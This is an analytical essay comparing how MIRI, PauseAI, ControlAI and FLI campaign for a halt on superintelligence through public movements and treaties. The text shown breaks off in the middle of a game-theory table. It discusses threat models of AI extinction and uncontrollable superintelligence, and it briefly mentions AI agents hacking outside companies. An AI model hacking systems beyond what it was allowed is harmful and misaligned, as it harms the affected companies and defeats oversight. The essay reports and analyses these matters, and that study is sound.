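# Why AI halt advocacy groups rely on public movements and treaties

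## The four groups, their demands and the possible explanations

AI halt advocacy groups campaign for a binding stop to the development of more capable general AI, or specifically of superintelligence, until stated conditions are met. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has released such a system, but frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are working towards one. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The campaigners mainly fear a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They think nobody knows how to align a system much smarter than its makers, and that failing to do so could lead to human extinction.

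Four organisations represent this position: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). All four want the public to push governments to impose a halt, and hope this will end in an international agreement. None of them makes persuading AI company executives a main part of its work. This seems odd at first, because a dozen executives who already admit the danger look easier to persuade than the voters of several large countries. Few companies train frontier models, and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

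Campaigners distinguish between inside and outside strategies. An inside strategy seeks change through jobs, board seats, advice or private talks within labs or governments. An outside strategy works through public opinion, constituents, the press, protest and open lobbying. In practice the two overlap. For example, a ControlAI adviser may brief a member of parliament in a private office, but the adviser asks for a public stance.

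Lab access also differs from insider leverage. Access means being able to talk to a lab's decision-makers or see its internal models and data, while leverage means being able to change what the lab does. A lab's safety researcher may test a model months before its release and still have no say over whether the lab trains the next one. A lab could give an advocacy group access by inviting it to meetings, but the group might still have no leverage, however many it attends.

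### Who the groups are and what they want stopped

MIRI, a US charity, is the oldest of the four. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and in 2023 the institute began to put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. If governments will not go that far, MIRI wants an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down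 a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. It does not want a permanent ban, and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (October 2026) shows Soares, by then the institute's president, still warning the public that AI could cause human extinction within a decade.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023. It became a registered non-profit foundation in February 2024 and now works as a federation of national chapters. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI work until people know how to continue safely and "under democratic control". The halt would cover the next generation of general models, whether or not they counted as superintelligent. PauseAI is small and has little money. According to da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement.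 PauseAI is building it*, by mid-2026 the organisation had more than fifteen national groups and about two hundred volunteer applications a month, and had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. Some of that money came from FLI.

Da Rui and Fournes were writing an urgent appeal for funds. PauseAI's money would last until October 2026, and it needed $300,000 a year to survive. PauseAI UK, which costs about £100,000 a year, could count on the central body only until the middle of the year, and its own first appeal had brought in about £5,000. But in September, Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people had joined the British campaign within days, after stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. On 21 November the campaign marched through London. Anadolu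 Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* put the crowd in the hundreds, while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put it at around 1,000 and added that PauseAI called the march its largest rally yet.

So PauseAI did survive past October, at least in Britain. But under the federal model each chapter is a separate legal entity that raises its own money, so the central account could be empty even while the London chapter is busy. People who sign up also don't necessarily donate. Four days after the march, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were still very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field.

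PauseAI US, founded by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with its own leadership, and collaborates only informally with the federation's chapters. Like MIRI, it is a 501(c)(3), the US tax status for charities, which caps lobbying and forbids election campaigning. It demands a pause on frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed, and divides its work between grassroots organising and lobbying. A PauseAI volunteer, commenting on *Overview AI safety outreach grassroots orgs*, said that the American group was better connected in Washington and more willing to protest against the labs, and that neither organisation had more than a few paid employees. Money has been short there too, and in November 2024 PauseAI US (2024) had funds only to the end of that year.

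ControlAI, whose founder and chief executive is Andrea Miotti, works in Britain and the United States. In Britain it is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a status that allows unlimited lobbying for a social purpose but gives donors no tax deduction. ControlAI's *About Us* lists a team of nine, mostly policy advisers, researchers and campaigners, and mentions draft bills for both countries. The group wants to stop the development of superintelligence, which it believes would put the human species at risk if it succeeded. *About Us* sets no condition for lifting a stop. Through its central programme, the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI aims to brief every relevant lawmaker and official and ask each for a public stance. In March 2026 it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for keeping humans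 in charge of AI, as did FLI and PauseAI.

FLI was founded in 2014 and is by far the largest of the four, with more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. It calls itself the world's oldest AI think tank, although MIRI was founded earlier. It can afford work that the others cannot, such as the multimillion-dollar US campaign for AI regulation it launched in February 2026. Its demand on superintelligence dates from 2025, although the announcement on its website is now dated March 2026. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in".

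This prohibition is conditional and narrower than what PauseAI asks for. Companies could keep improving AI tools for medicine or energy, and FLI encourages them to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But FLI sets the threshold for superintelligence a little lower than the usual definition does, including any AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

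### Six explanations and what each would lead one to expect

A full explanation of the public route has to cover both why these groups want a halt at all and why they seek it from voters and governments when they could go to the labs. Several of the proposed explanations cover only one of these.

Distrust of motives is the belief that lab leaders are reckless, self-interested or dishonest. A group that acts mainly on this belief would care a great deal about who is in charge. It would go easier on a lab with a better record, relent when a lab replaces its leaders, and accept a superintelligence project run by a developer it trusts, such as a public laboratory. It would turn to the public after particular betrayals, such as a lab breaking a pledge. If a group opposes every possible developer, even those it trusts, that would count against distrust as the main cause.

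Doubt about adequacy is the belief that no existing lab, however well meaning, could build superintelligence safely. The developer's character hardly matters to a group that holds this belief, so a real advance in alignment should soften its demand more than a new chief executive would. The published conditions fit this well, since MIRI, PauseAI and FLI all tie the end of the halt to what people know. Soares and Yudkowsky go furthest. MIRI reports that both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its present level of cognitive ability, a judgement that covers MIRI's own researchers as much as OpenAI's. But doubt about adequacy explains the demand for a halt better than it explains the reliance on public movements and treaties, because someone who holds this belief could still work by asking lab executives directly to stop.

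According to the race argument, persuading one lab or country to stop is futile because rivals will overtake it, so only a rule that binds everyone works. If this argument explains why the groups rely on public movements and treaties, they should place little value on one lab's unilateral pause, place more on a promise to stop if the others do, and judge national laws by whether they lead to an international one. PauseAI puts race dynamics first among the reasons why no pause exists yet. It also proposes to lobby Nvidia, TSMC and ASML directly, because a pause by any one of them would pause the whole industry. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used in large training runs, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on ASML's lithography machines. This exception to PauseAI's public route is hard to explain unless the group wants one decision that binds all competitors, since a group that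 avoided companies on principle would not lobby them. PauseAI UK's campaign for a British law on AI liability is harder to explain this way, because a British statute cannot restrain a lab in China. PauseAI UK defends such laws as good for safety in themselves and as a source of influence and credibility.

Lack of access and lack of leverage need separate tests. If lack of access explains the choice, groups that gain access should soften their demands, or at least shift some of their effort to private work, and groups that had access from the start should have used it first and gone public only when it failed. If lack of leverage explains the choice, better access should change nothing, and the groups should direct their efforts wherever they think the power lies.

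Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that ordinary people together probably have a larger effect than the AI companies, because politicians dread being blamed for a disaster after a clear warning. He adds that the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority. Anyone who accepts this argument would campaign publicly even if they had allies at every AI lab.

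Not everyone inside the groups accepts it. When MIRI changed course, Lisa Thiergart, then on its staff, recorded her dissent. She expected more impact from influencing lab decision-makers and building a research consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. So MIRI's leadership knew of this alternative and chose a different approach.

Democratic legitimacy is a moral reason, while the others are mostly tactical. The principle is that a private company has no right to impose a risk of extinction on people who never agreed to it. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said in the announcement by Hardin, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." A group that acts mainly on this principle should demand public consent as a separate condition that still applies after engineers have solved the safety problem. It should object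 to a secret deal between labs and governments, even one that produced a halt, and accept a well-informed public decision to go ahead. FLI sets such a condition, and PauseAI asks for democratic control. MIRI's conditions concern knowledge and security, with no mention of consent, so legitimacy explains its choice rather poorly.

Organisational fit could explain the groups' tactics without reference to their beliefs about labs, because groups do what their skills, money and legal status allow. PauseAI has many volunteers and little cash, and protests are cheap. ControlAI has a tax status that suits lobbying. If fit were the main cause, tactics should change when budgets or staff change, even if beliefs stay the same, and an institute full of technical researchers should continue doing research. MIRI instead moved towards policy, even though its charitable status limited its policy work and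 Thiergart objected that research was its comparative advantage.

PauseAI's spending plans are also evidence against the fit explanation. Da Rui and Fournes set out what they would do with $300,000, $1 million or $3.5 million a year. The larger sums would pay for organisers, a policy director, public affairs staff and paid campaigns. None of the three budgets includes a programme of work with the labs, so a lack of money is evidently not what keeps PauseAI from working with them.

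Fit is a better explanation of which group does which job within the public route. Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme from Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, in which PauseAI is the "Change Agent" that organises citizens, while ControlAI and MIRI are "Reformers" who brief officials and draft policy. Even there, a group's legal status may be a result of its strategy rather than a cause, since founders who mean to lobby will choose a legal form that lets them.

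### Why several explanations can hold at once, and what a stated reason is worth

None of the six explanations rules out the others. A group may doubt that any lab is up to the job, conclude that nobody should attempt it yet, see that one lab abstaining would change little, look for an authority able to bind them all, and then take on the part of that work its people do best. That reasoning combines adequacy, the race argument, leverage and fit, and each addresses a different question. Da Rui and Fournes instead combine explanations by sorting the companies and states they want to influence. Some do not know about the risk and need to be told. Some know but stay in the race because they think dropping out would make the outcome worse, so they need a credible way to stop together. Others are reckless, and only a binding rule will restrain them. Distrust of motives applies only to this last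 group, but the same treaty is meant to cover all three.

This makes the explanations hard to test. If a group gained access to a lab and kept its demands unchanged, that would show that the demands did not depend on being shut out. Exclusion could still have influenced the original choice, because a second belief might have been enough to sustain the demands afterwards. The informative cases are those in which the explanations imply different choices, such as when a lab is careful and has trusted leaders, or when a campaigner has friends who work there.

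Agreement among the four groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. FLI has funded PauseAI, and PauseAI UK generally defers to groups such as MIRI for draft treaty texts. If all four give the same reason, some may have picked it up from the others rather than reached it separately.

The reason a group gives in public is only weak evidence of its motive, since people write for an audience. Da Rui and Fournes were addressing donors, who will not fund a movement unless they believe that movements matter. The two are open about choosing their public message for its effect. They call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", explain that a movement needs one clear demand, and describe a 2026 campaign about jobs as an accessible way into the subject of extinction. This is not dishonest, but it makes PauseAI's slogans a poor guide to why it chose to campaign.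 People can also find their reasons after they have made a decision. Someone who enjoys organising more than machine learning will easily find arguments that the world needs organisers.

Statements against a group's interests deserve more weight, and so do statements made before it had a strategy to defend. Soares's verdict on MIRI's research meets both criteria because it was an admission of failure, made more than two years before the institute had a public campaign to justify.

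## What the groups' own plans say and the reasons they give

### MIRI: the least unlikely plan

Soares's admission left MIRI without a plan. Its staff spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a new one, and the institute set out its choice in January 2024. MIRI would describe the danger to a broad audience so that extinction from AI became a normal topic. That would make it easier for policymakers and the people who influence them to take the subject seriously, and the major governments might then agree to a halt. Until 2023, MIRI had mostly addressed technical readers who might do alignment research themselves.

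MIRI said it changed because it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hope that officials and the public would listen. It thought researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had made little progress on alignment compared with what the problem required. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, nine years away.

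The public reaction encouraged MIRI. In a March 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many readers from outside the field responded more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also began to warn of the danger. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

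MIRI wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Even if policymakers would not listen yet, MIRI thought the work could set precedents for them to build on after an AI disaster that fell short of extinction.

MIRI is comparing odds here, and the comparison doesn't depend on the character of lab leaders. It gave up on the technical route because it doubted that route would be adequate, and it chose policy because the public mood had changed. If MIRI meant what it wrote, an alignment breakthrough or a hostile public should make it reconsider. But MIRI gave no separate estimate for persuading the labs, the option Thiergart preferred. That option falls under "all other plans", so a reader cannot tell whether MIRI rated it just below policy or far below.

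MIRI also worries that the regulators running a halt would struggle to recognise when it had become safe to go on. Soares therefore suggests that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead work on emulating human brains or enhancing human intelligence, where the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise. Someone who mainly distrusted the labs would have no reason to propose this, since a halt run by a trusted public body would be enough.

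Yudkowsky distrusts the AI labs, some more than others, but he does not let that affect what he asks for. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that he told the *New York Times* that the labs' staff were "crazed mad scientists", that OpenAI's management was "noticeably worse than the pack", and that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better. He added that these differences do not matter and that the law should treat every lab alike. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Soares, gives his reason. It argues that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone dies. His comments are good evidence that distrust is not the main cause of the reliance on public movements and treaties, because praising some of Anthropic's staff did nothing to help his campaign.

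The Decoder takes Yudkowsky to mean that everything short of total prohibition is worthless, including safety research and model testing. That position goes further than MIRI's in 2024, when it still planned to expand its research team and welcomed an off switch as a step forward. Yudkowsky told the *Times* that he would count only an effective treaty as a success and that anything less was "a sad little consolation prize", though MIRI as an institution would accept some lesser measures.

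### ControlAI: the case against placing trusted people

ControlAI also wants a treaty in the end, but it starts with individual lawmakers. *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for campaigners to draft policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They would then inform everyone relevant to the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade each of them to take a stance on those policies. The policies would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research. Companies would need a licence for advanced work and would have to show, before running a system, that it would not use a prohibited capability. Individual countries would pass these laws first, then build enough agreement and pressure for an international treaty. ControlAI calls the plan "simple, obvious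 even" and says nobody had genuinely tried it.

The argument for doing it this way is in ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* (DIP stands for Direct Institutional Plan). A good plan, ControlAI argues, has to pass four tests:

- It is strategic, which means that it would solve the whole problem if it worked.
- It is public, so that anyone can read it and its supporters say openly what they believe.
- It is scalable, so that more people and money make it work better.
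- It is democratic, in that it strengthens democratic institutions and does not concentrate power.

ControlAI thinks that most earlier work on AI risk fails at least one of these. It argues that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, fails the strategic test because it lacks leverage. If METR's tests worked perfectly and revealed a very dangerous system, METR would tell a company or a government and hope that it acted, but nothing would stop the company from ignoring the report and carrying on.

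The Direct Institutional Plan does not clearly pass the strategic test either. After ControlAI briefs lawmakers, they still have to pass the bans, and rival powers still have to agree to enforce them. ControlAI says its plan covers the whole problem because success would mean national laws and a treaty, but that only makes the hardest step part of the definition of success. ControlAI does at least name the action it wants and ask a particular person to support it, whereas by its account METR leaves both open.

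Plans to place trusted people in influential positions, at AI companies or in government, fail the other three tests. They do not scale, because there are few such jobs, and allies end up competing for them and undermining each other. They are not public, because they depend on secrecy, which also stops them from growing. They are undemocratic, because a few people decide who deserves trust and citizens have no say.

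ControlAI mainly criticizes Open Philanthropy here, the largest funder in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. According to ControlAI, Open Philanthropy first gave OpenAI a grant in exchange for a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's founder and leader. When that influence faded, Karnofsky and another funder, the FTX Future Fund, helped to found Anthropic. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, her brother Dario is its chief executive, and Karnofsky has since joined the company. Open Philanthropy also gave over $80 million to the think tank CSET, which placed fellows in the US Department of Commerce under President Biden, and paid to start the Horizon Institute, which funds placements in Congress and federal agencies. ControlAI objects that Open Philanthropy's leaders alone judged who was trustworthy, and that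 nobody told the public about the risks or asked the public what to do about them.

Karnofsky, by contrast, expects someone to build superintelligence soon, so he wants the builders to be what he calls "cautious actors". If he is right, who builds it first matters a great deal, and putting careful people in the lead could reduce the risk even if it does nothing for democracy. He also says safety work now offers plenty of concrete, well-defined projects, both technical and non-technical, which would make the shortage of jobs less of a problem than ControlAI thinks.

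Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* gives a similar argument from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who was defending the company's decision to drop a promise to pause. He argued that Anthropic makes the world little safer by holding back its own models if rivals release dangerous ones anyway. In his view, staying at the frontier lets the company do safety research on the most capable systems and gives it a platform to call for regulation. Kaplan said that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others went ahead, it would not have "any real credibility to talk about risks at all".

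Kaplan and the halt groups therefore agree that one lab stopping alone would achieve little. Kaplan concludes that a careful lab should keep up with the others until there are rules, while the groups conclude that everyone has to stop together. The choice depends on how likely a binding rule is and whether a careful lab could make superintelligence safe if it got there first. Yudkowsky thinks it could not, in which case a careful lab at the front only joins the race that kills everyone. Karnofsky thinks it might, and if so, a failed public campaign will have taken up the time of people who could have helped inside a lab.

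Of the six explanations, democratic legitimacy fits ControlAI's argument best. ControlAI says that plans like Open Philanthropy's are unlikely to succeed and would weaken democratic institutions even if they did, so its objection is not purely tactical.

ControlAI's argument also expresses a good deal of distrust, mostly of people who worried about AI risk and kept quiet. It accuses many of them of playing down extinction to the public and governments for over a decade. One of its examples is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper that Dario Amodei co-wrote with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The paper never mentions extinction, although both men discussed it elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because researchers have other reasons to keep speculation out of a technical paper. The accusation also fits the years before 2023 much better than the years since, when lab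 heads have publicly warned of extinction, as ControlAI points out. ControlAI also criticizes an ally, tracing the habit of secrecy to an early plan by Yudkowsky, but it notes that he has since changed his mind.

### PauseAI: giving politicians a reason to act

ControlAI assumes that many lawmakers will act once they understand the danger, but PauseAI's leaders doubt it. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a ControlAI adviser giving an excellent briefing to a member of the European Parliament (MEP), who believes nearly all of it but does nothing. Acting would mean opposing an industry whose investment her own government is seeking, and no voter has ever written to her about the danger. Da Rui and Fournes say they met this problem in February 2026 at a conference they ran in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

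Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market and keep the clients, but one who loses alone goes out of business. Fournes argues that people who privately worry about AI stay quiet because being wrong alone is much riskier than being wrong with others. PauseAI wants politicians who speak up to have support, so it aims to build a constituency, meaning organised voters whom politicians can count and expect to remember the issue at an election.

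Da Rui and Fournes think that a pause needs five things:

1. a public mandate strong enough to make signing a treaty politically rewarding
2. agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is the responsible choice
3. enough political will in several major powers that refusing to cooperate looks unattractive
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
5. the ability to turn a sudden event into political action

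PauseAI says it can supply the mandate, the political will and the readiness for a sudden event. The rest would come mostly from credible experts and policy organisations, so PauseAI does not claim it can get a pause alone.

In da Rui and Fournes's account, backing a pause stops being politically damaging once politicians can see enough organised supporters. Some governments then act, perhaps treating AI as a matter of national security, and holding out becomes harder as others join them. Finally, some shock brings a surge of people into the movement and makes a treaty possible for a short time. They want money now because a movement must already exist to use that opportunity. They also fear that governments will find it harder to restrain the labs after building the labs' systems into public infrastructure and defence.

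The claim about political will in major powers is the least convincing. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when da Rui and Fournes wrote, only contacts and plans to expand. The movement can pressure European governments, but a treaty without China would not achieve what PauseAI wants. Da Rui and Fournes reply that China has its own reasons to want limits, and that people in each country will find it easier to demand a pause if they see others doing the same. They also admit that countries agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without strong constituencies behind them. They think AI is different because the incentives to keep developing it are much stronger.

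PauseAI's main argument is therefore about leverage, over politicians more than over labs. Its essay divides companies and states into the unaware, the trapped and the reckless, and only the reckless warrant distrust. PauseAI wants to make a joint pause politically rewarding for the trapped and to have them ready to sign when their rivals do, which means treating them as future partners.

The group's other writing is sometimes harsher. In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* treated the dispute as proof of a race to the bottom, and a reader who praised the article quoted it as saying, "Neither corporations nor governments can be trusted." If PauseAI believes that, it can hardly expect politicians to agree a treaty out of goodwill, but its plan relies instead on voters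 making it politically damaging for them to do nothing.

PauseAI's second proposed route to a halt is to lobby three companies in the chip supply chain, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the governments that have power over them. It does not explain why a company would give up the sales. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), FLI director Anthony Aguirre wrote that specialised AI hardware was a fairly small part of most such companies' business, but named Nvidia as a clear exception. PauseAI would therefore do better to start with TSMC and ASML, which have less to lose, or with the Taiwanese and Dutch governments. Aguirre instead wants governments to set a legal limit on computing and rely on a handful of hardware companies to check that everyone keeps to it, so nobody has to persuade a chip company to pause.

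### FLI: whether lab leaders are trapped or untrustworthy

FLI released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It demands a prohibition and sets two conditions for lifting it, but does not specify who should impose the prohibition or how. According to the preamble, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else knows it. PauseAI wants something similar for politicians, because people speak up more easily when they can see they are not alone.

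By the end of the month, almost 65,000 people had signed. They included seven former members of Congress and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. FLI advertised the lab researchers' names, which suggests that it doesn't regard everyone at the labs as an opponent. In Hardin's announcement, Bengio explained the two conditions. Scientists must first work out how to design AI that cannot harm people, and the public must have "a much stronger say" in the decision.

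Aguirre is the one who sets out a plan of action. In his example, the US executive would first ask companies, citing national security, to stop any training run that used more than a fixed amount of computing. The limit was higher than any existing model had needed, so it would have blocked the next generation and left current products alone. The request would cover companies based in the US, doing business there or using chips made there. The US would press other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, the US would also require companies to register large training runs and chipmakers to build in controls. The US, China and the other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an international agency to enforce it.

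The threat to lift the pause fits the race argument. Aguirre wants the US to stop first, but not to stop alone for long. He says competition makes it very difficult for any party to stop unilaterally, so governments have to stop the companies, and then agreements between governments have to stop the governments.

Aguirre also doubts that anyone could control superintelligence. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's rules might require it to do what the fern wants, but the fern could not understand what the company was doing, let alone correct it. The comparison applies whether a company, a government laboratory or a charity runs the system. Even if engineers solved alignment, he thinks AGI could still concentrate power, put most people out of work and start wars between countries that feared falling behind. On that view, neither a better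 lab nor better science would be enough, and the decision to go further should come only after a global discussion that includes everyone, which is essentially the statement's second condition.

Aguirre thinks some of the people running the labs have altruistic motives but many want money, power or both. He writes that each company and country believes it would make the best use of the power. He also complains that AI companies say they support reasonable regulation and then oppose nearly every actual proposal. His example is SB 1047, a fairly mild California safety bill that most of them opposed. But he expects executives to avoid building the most dangerous systems if they themselves are at risk, so he wants the law to make them personally liable for such systems, in some cases under criminal law.

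Max Tegmark, FLI's president, has been less consistent. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and no lab paused. Six months later Tegmark said he had never expected the letter to stop the labs, because competition had become so intense. Many company leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race to the bottom. That October, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, he wrote that "perverse profit incentives" were driving reckless scaling at the expense of safety. He asked for a licensing system that would require developers to prove a system was fit for release and would deny licences to uncontrollable AI.

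By early 2026 Tegmark had become more critical. In an interview for TechCrunch's *The trap Anthropic built for itself*, he said "the road to hell is paved with good intentions" and traced the labs' troubles to their choice, years earlier, to resist binding rules and promise to govern themselves. Anthropic had just dropped its central safety pledge, and with no law in place it had little protection from outside pressure.

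The two accounts are compatible. A company can be trapped in a situation it helped create, and lab leaders who sincerely want a pause may still have lobbied against the rules that would have given them one. But the second account gives FLI another reason not to rely on talking to executives. If the labs were only trapped, FLI could ask them to campaign for a binding rule, since they would benefit too. If they also resist such rules, FLI has to pursue one without their help. Aguirre's complaint about SB 1047 suggests that FLI had believed this for some time.

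Lab leaders have since called for restraint too. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for a slowdown in September 2026, while Donald Trump warned that tighter safety rules could hand China an advantage. A leader trapped by competition would make such a call, but so would one who wanted to look responsible, because a public call requires little of the leader until someone acts on it. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described the two calls as a rare moment of agreement among the major labs but saw other forces still pushing for acceleration. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

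Nine days after Cheng's article, ControlAI appealed to governments rather than to the labs. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged them to ban superintelligence now and not wait for another warning shot. The race argument predicts this response, because Amodei and Altman could not bind their competitors even if they were entirely sincere, but distrust of the labs would predict it too.

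### The reasons side by side

The table sets the reasons in these plans, and in their authors' public remarks, against the six explanations.

| Explanation | MIRI | PauseAI | ControlAI | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of motives | Yudkowsky expresses it but says it should not affect the law | Applies to the reckless, not to the unaware or the trapped | Aimed mostly at safety insiders who kept quiet | Present, and stronger by 2026 |
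| Doubt about adequacy | Main reason | Stated: labs underestimate how hard alignment is | Taken for granted more than argued | A main reason, extended to every institution |
| Race argument | Implied by the demand for an international agreement | Main reason for wanting a treaty | Stated briefly: countries must agree on rules in the end | Main reason for going to governments |
| Lack of access or leverage | Neither given as a reason | Leverage over politicians is central; access not mentioned | Leverage is central; access not mentioned | Access not given as a reason; Tegmark has spoken privately with lab leaders |
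| Democratic legitimacy | Absent | Stated: development only under democratic control | Main reason | A separate condition for lifting the ban |
| Organisational fit | Mentioned only as an obstacle, since charity status limits policy work | Explains which parts of the work it takes on | Not given; anyone can follow the plan | Not given |

No group says that it went to the public because the labs would not talk to it. Lack of access could still be a cause, since a group that the labs had shut out might not want donors and lawmakers to know. A group with good contacts might also never think to mention them, so only the history of who met whom can show whether lack of access was a cause.

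The plans also rarely make clear which of their reasons are essential to their conclusions. ControlAI gives four tests and finds that its rivals fail them, but does not say whether it would still oppose an inside strategy that failed only one. Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI and Anthropic is unusually helpful because he names a difference between the labs and says it does not matter. Most of the other texts simply list their reasons.

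Some of the plans may also give reasons for choices the groups had already made. ControlAI published the Direct Institutional Plan after a successful pilot campaign with British lawmakers, and da Rui and Fournes wrote their essay when PauseAI had been protesting for three years. People tend to find principles that support a method once it has worked, though the groups may have had the same reasons from the start.

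Leaders write the plans, and their members may have joined for other reasons. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the essay by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other AI risks or grievances.

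## The theoretical argument that one careful lab would not be enough

Yudkowsky's view that the law should treat every lab alike makes sense only if one careful lab cannot change the outcome. He explained why he thinks it cannot in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he wrote in April 2026 after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He wanted to convince people who fear extinction that attacking an AI company would be useless as well as wrong, and most of his reasons also apply to peaceful attempts to change one company.

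### Why stopping one lab changes little

Yudkowsky imagines that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, decides the work is too dangerous and tries to shut the lab down. He expects Google to fire and replace Hassabis. If Google's own founders closed its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia can sell everything it makes. No single researcher is essential, since somebody else would have the next idea a few months later.

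Yudkowsky thinks partial success achieves less in AI than in most campaigns, because a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. Blocking one coal-fired power station still reduces carbon dioxide emissions a little. In his view, closing 5 per cent of AI research would only postpone everyone's death, rather than save 5 per cent of lives. The delay would be less than 5 per cent of the remaining time, because research does not slow down in proportion to the number of people doing it.

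He applies the same reasoning to countries. When campaigners asked him about a national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence in another country's data centre could kill them just as easily. The campaigners later added to their proposal a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He thinks customers can decide for themselves about a product that endangers only them, and a city or country can regulate one that endangers bystanders, but a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet needs a treaty.

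The prediction about Hassabis is hard to test, but lab heads seem to have some room to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training after AI agents hacked outside companies, and both kept their chief executives. It added that neither wanted to slow so much that customers left for a competitor. Yudkowsky's argument still holds if the room to slow down is too small to matter. It is weaker on the value of delay, because closing part of the field would help if researchers could use a few extra months to make real progress on alignment.

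Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could persuade the people in charge. He thinks the industry selects founders and investors who cannot see the difficulties, and that if Elon Musk were open to persuasion he would not be running an AI company. That now looks too strong, because Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But the argument about replacement doesn't depend on executives being stubborn, because it concerns what happens after one of them agrees to stop.

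### Whether labs need reassurance or enforcement

Two labs that would both like to stop may still race, and there are two different reasons why. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, can separate these reasons. Suppose each lab either stops or races. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for the lab making the choice.

| The lab's choice | If its rival stops | If its rival races |
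|---|---|---|
| Stop (both games) | 4 | 0 |
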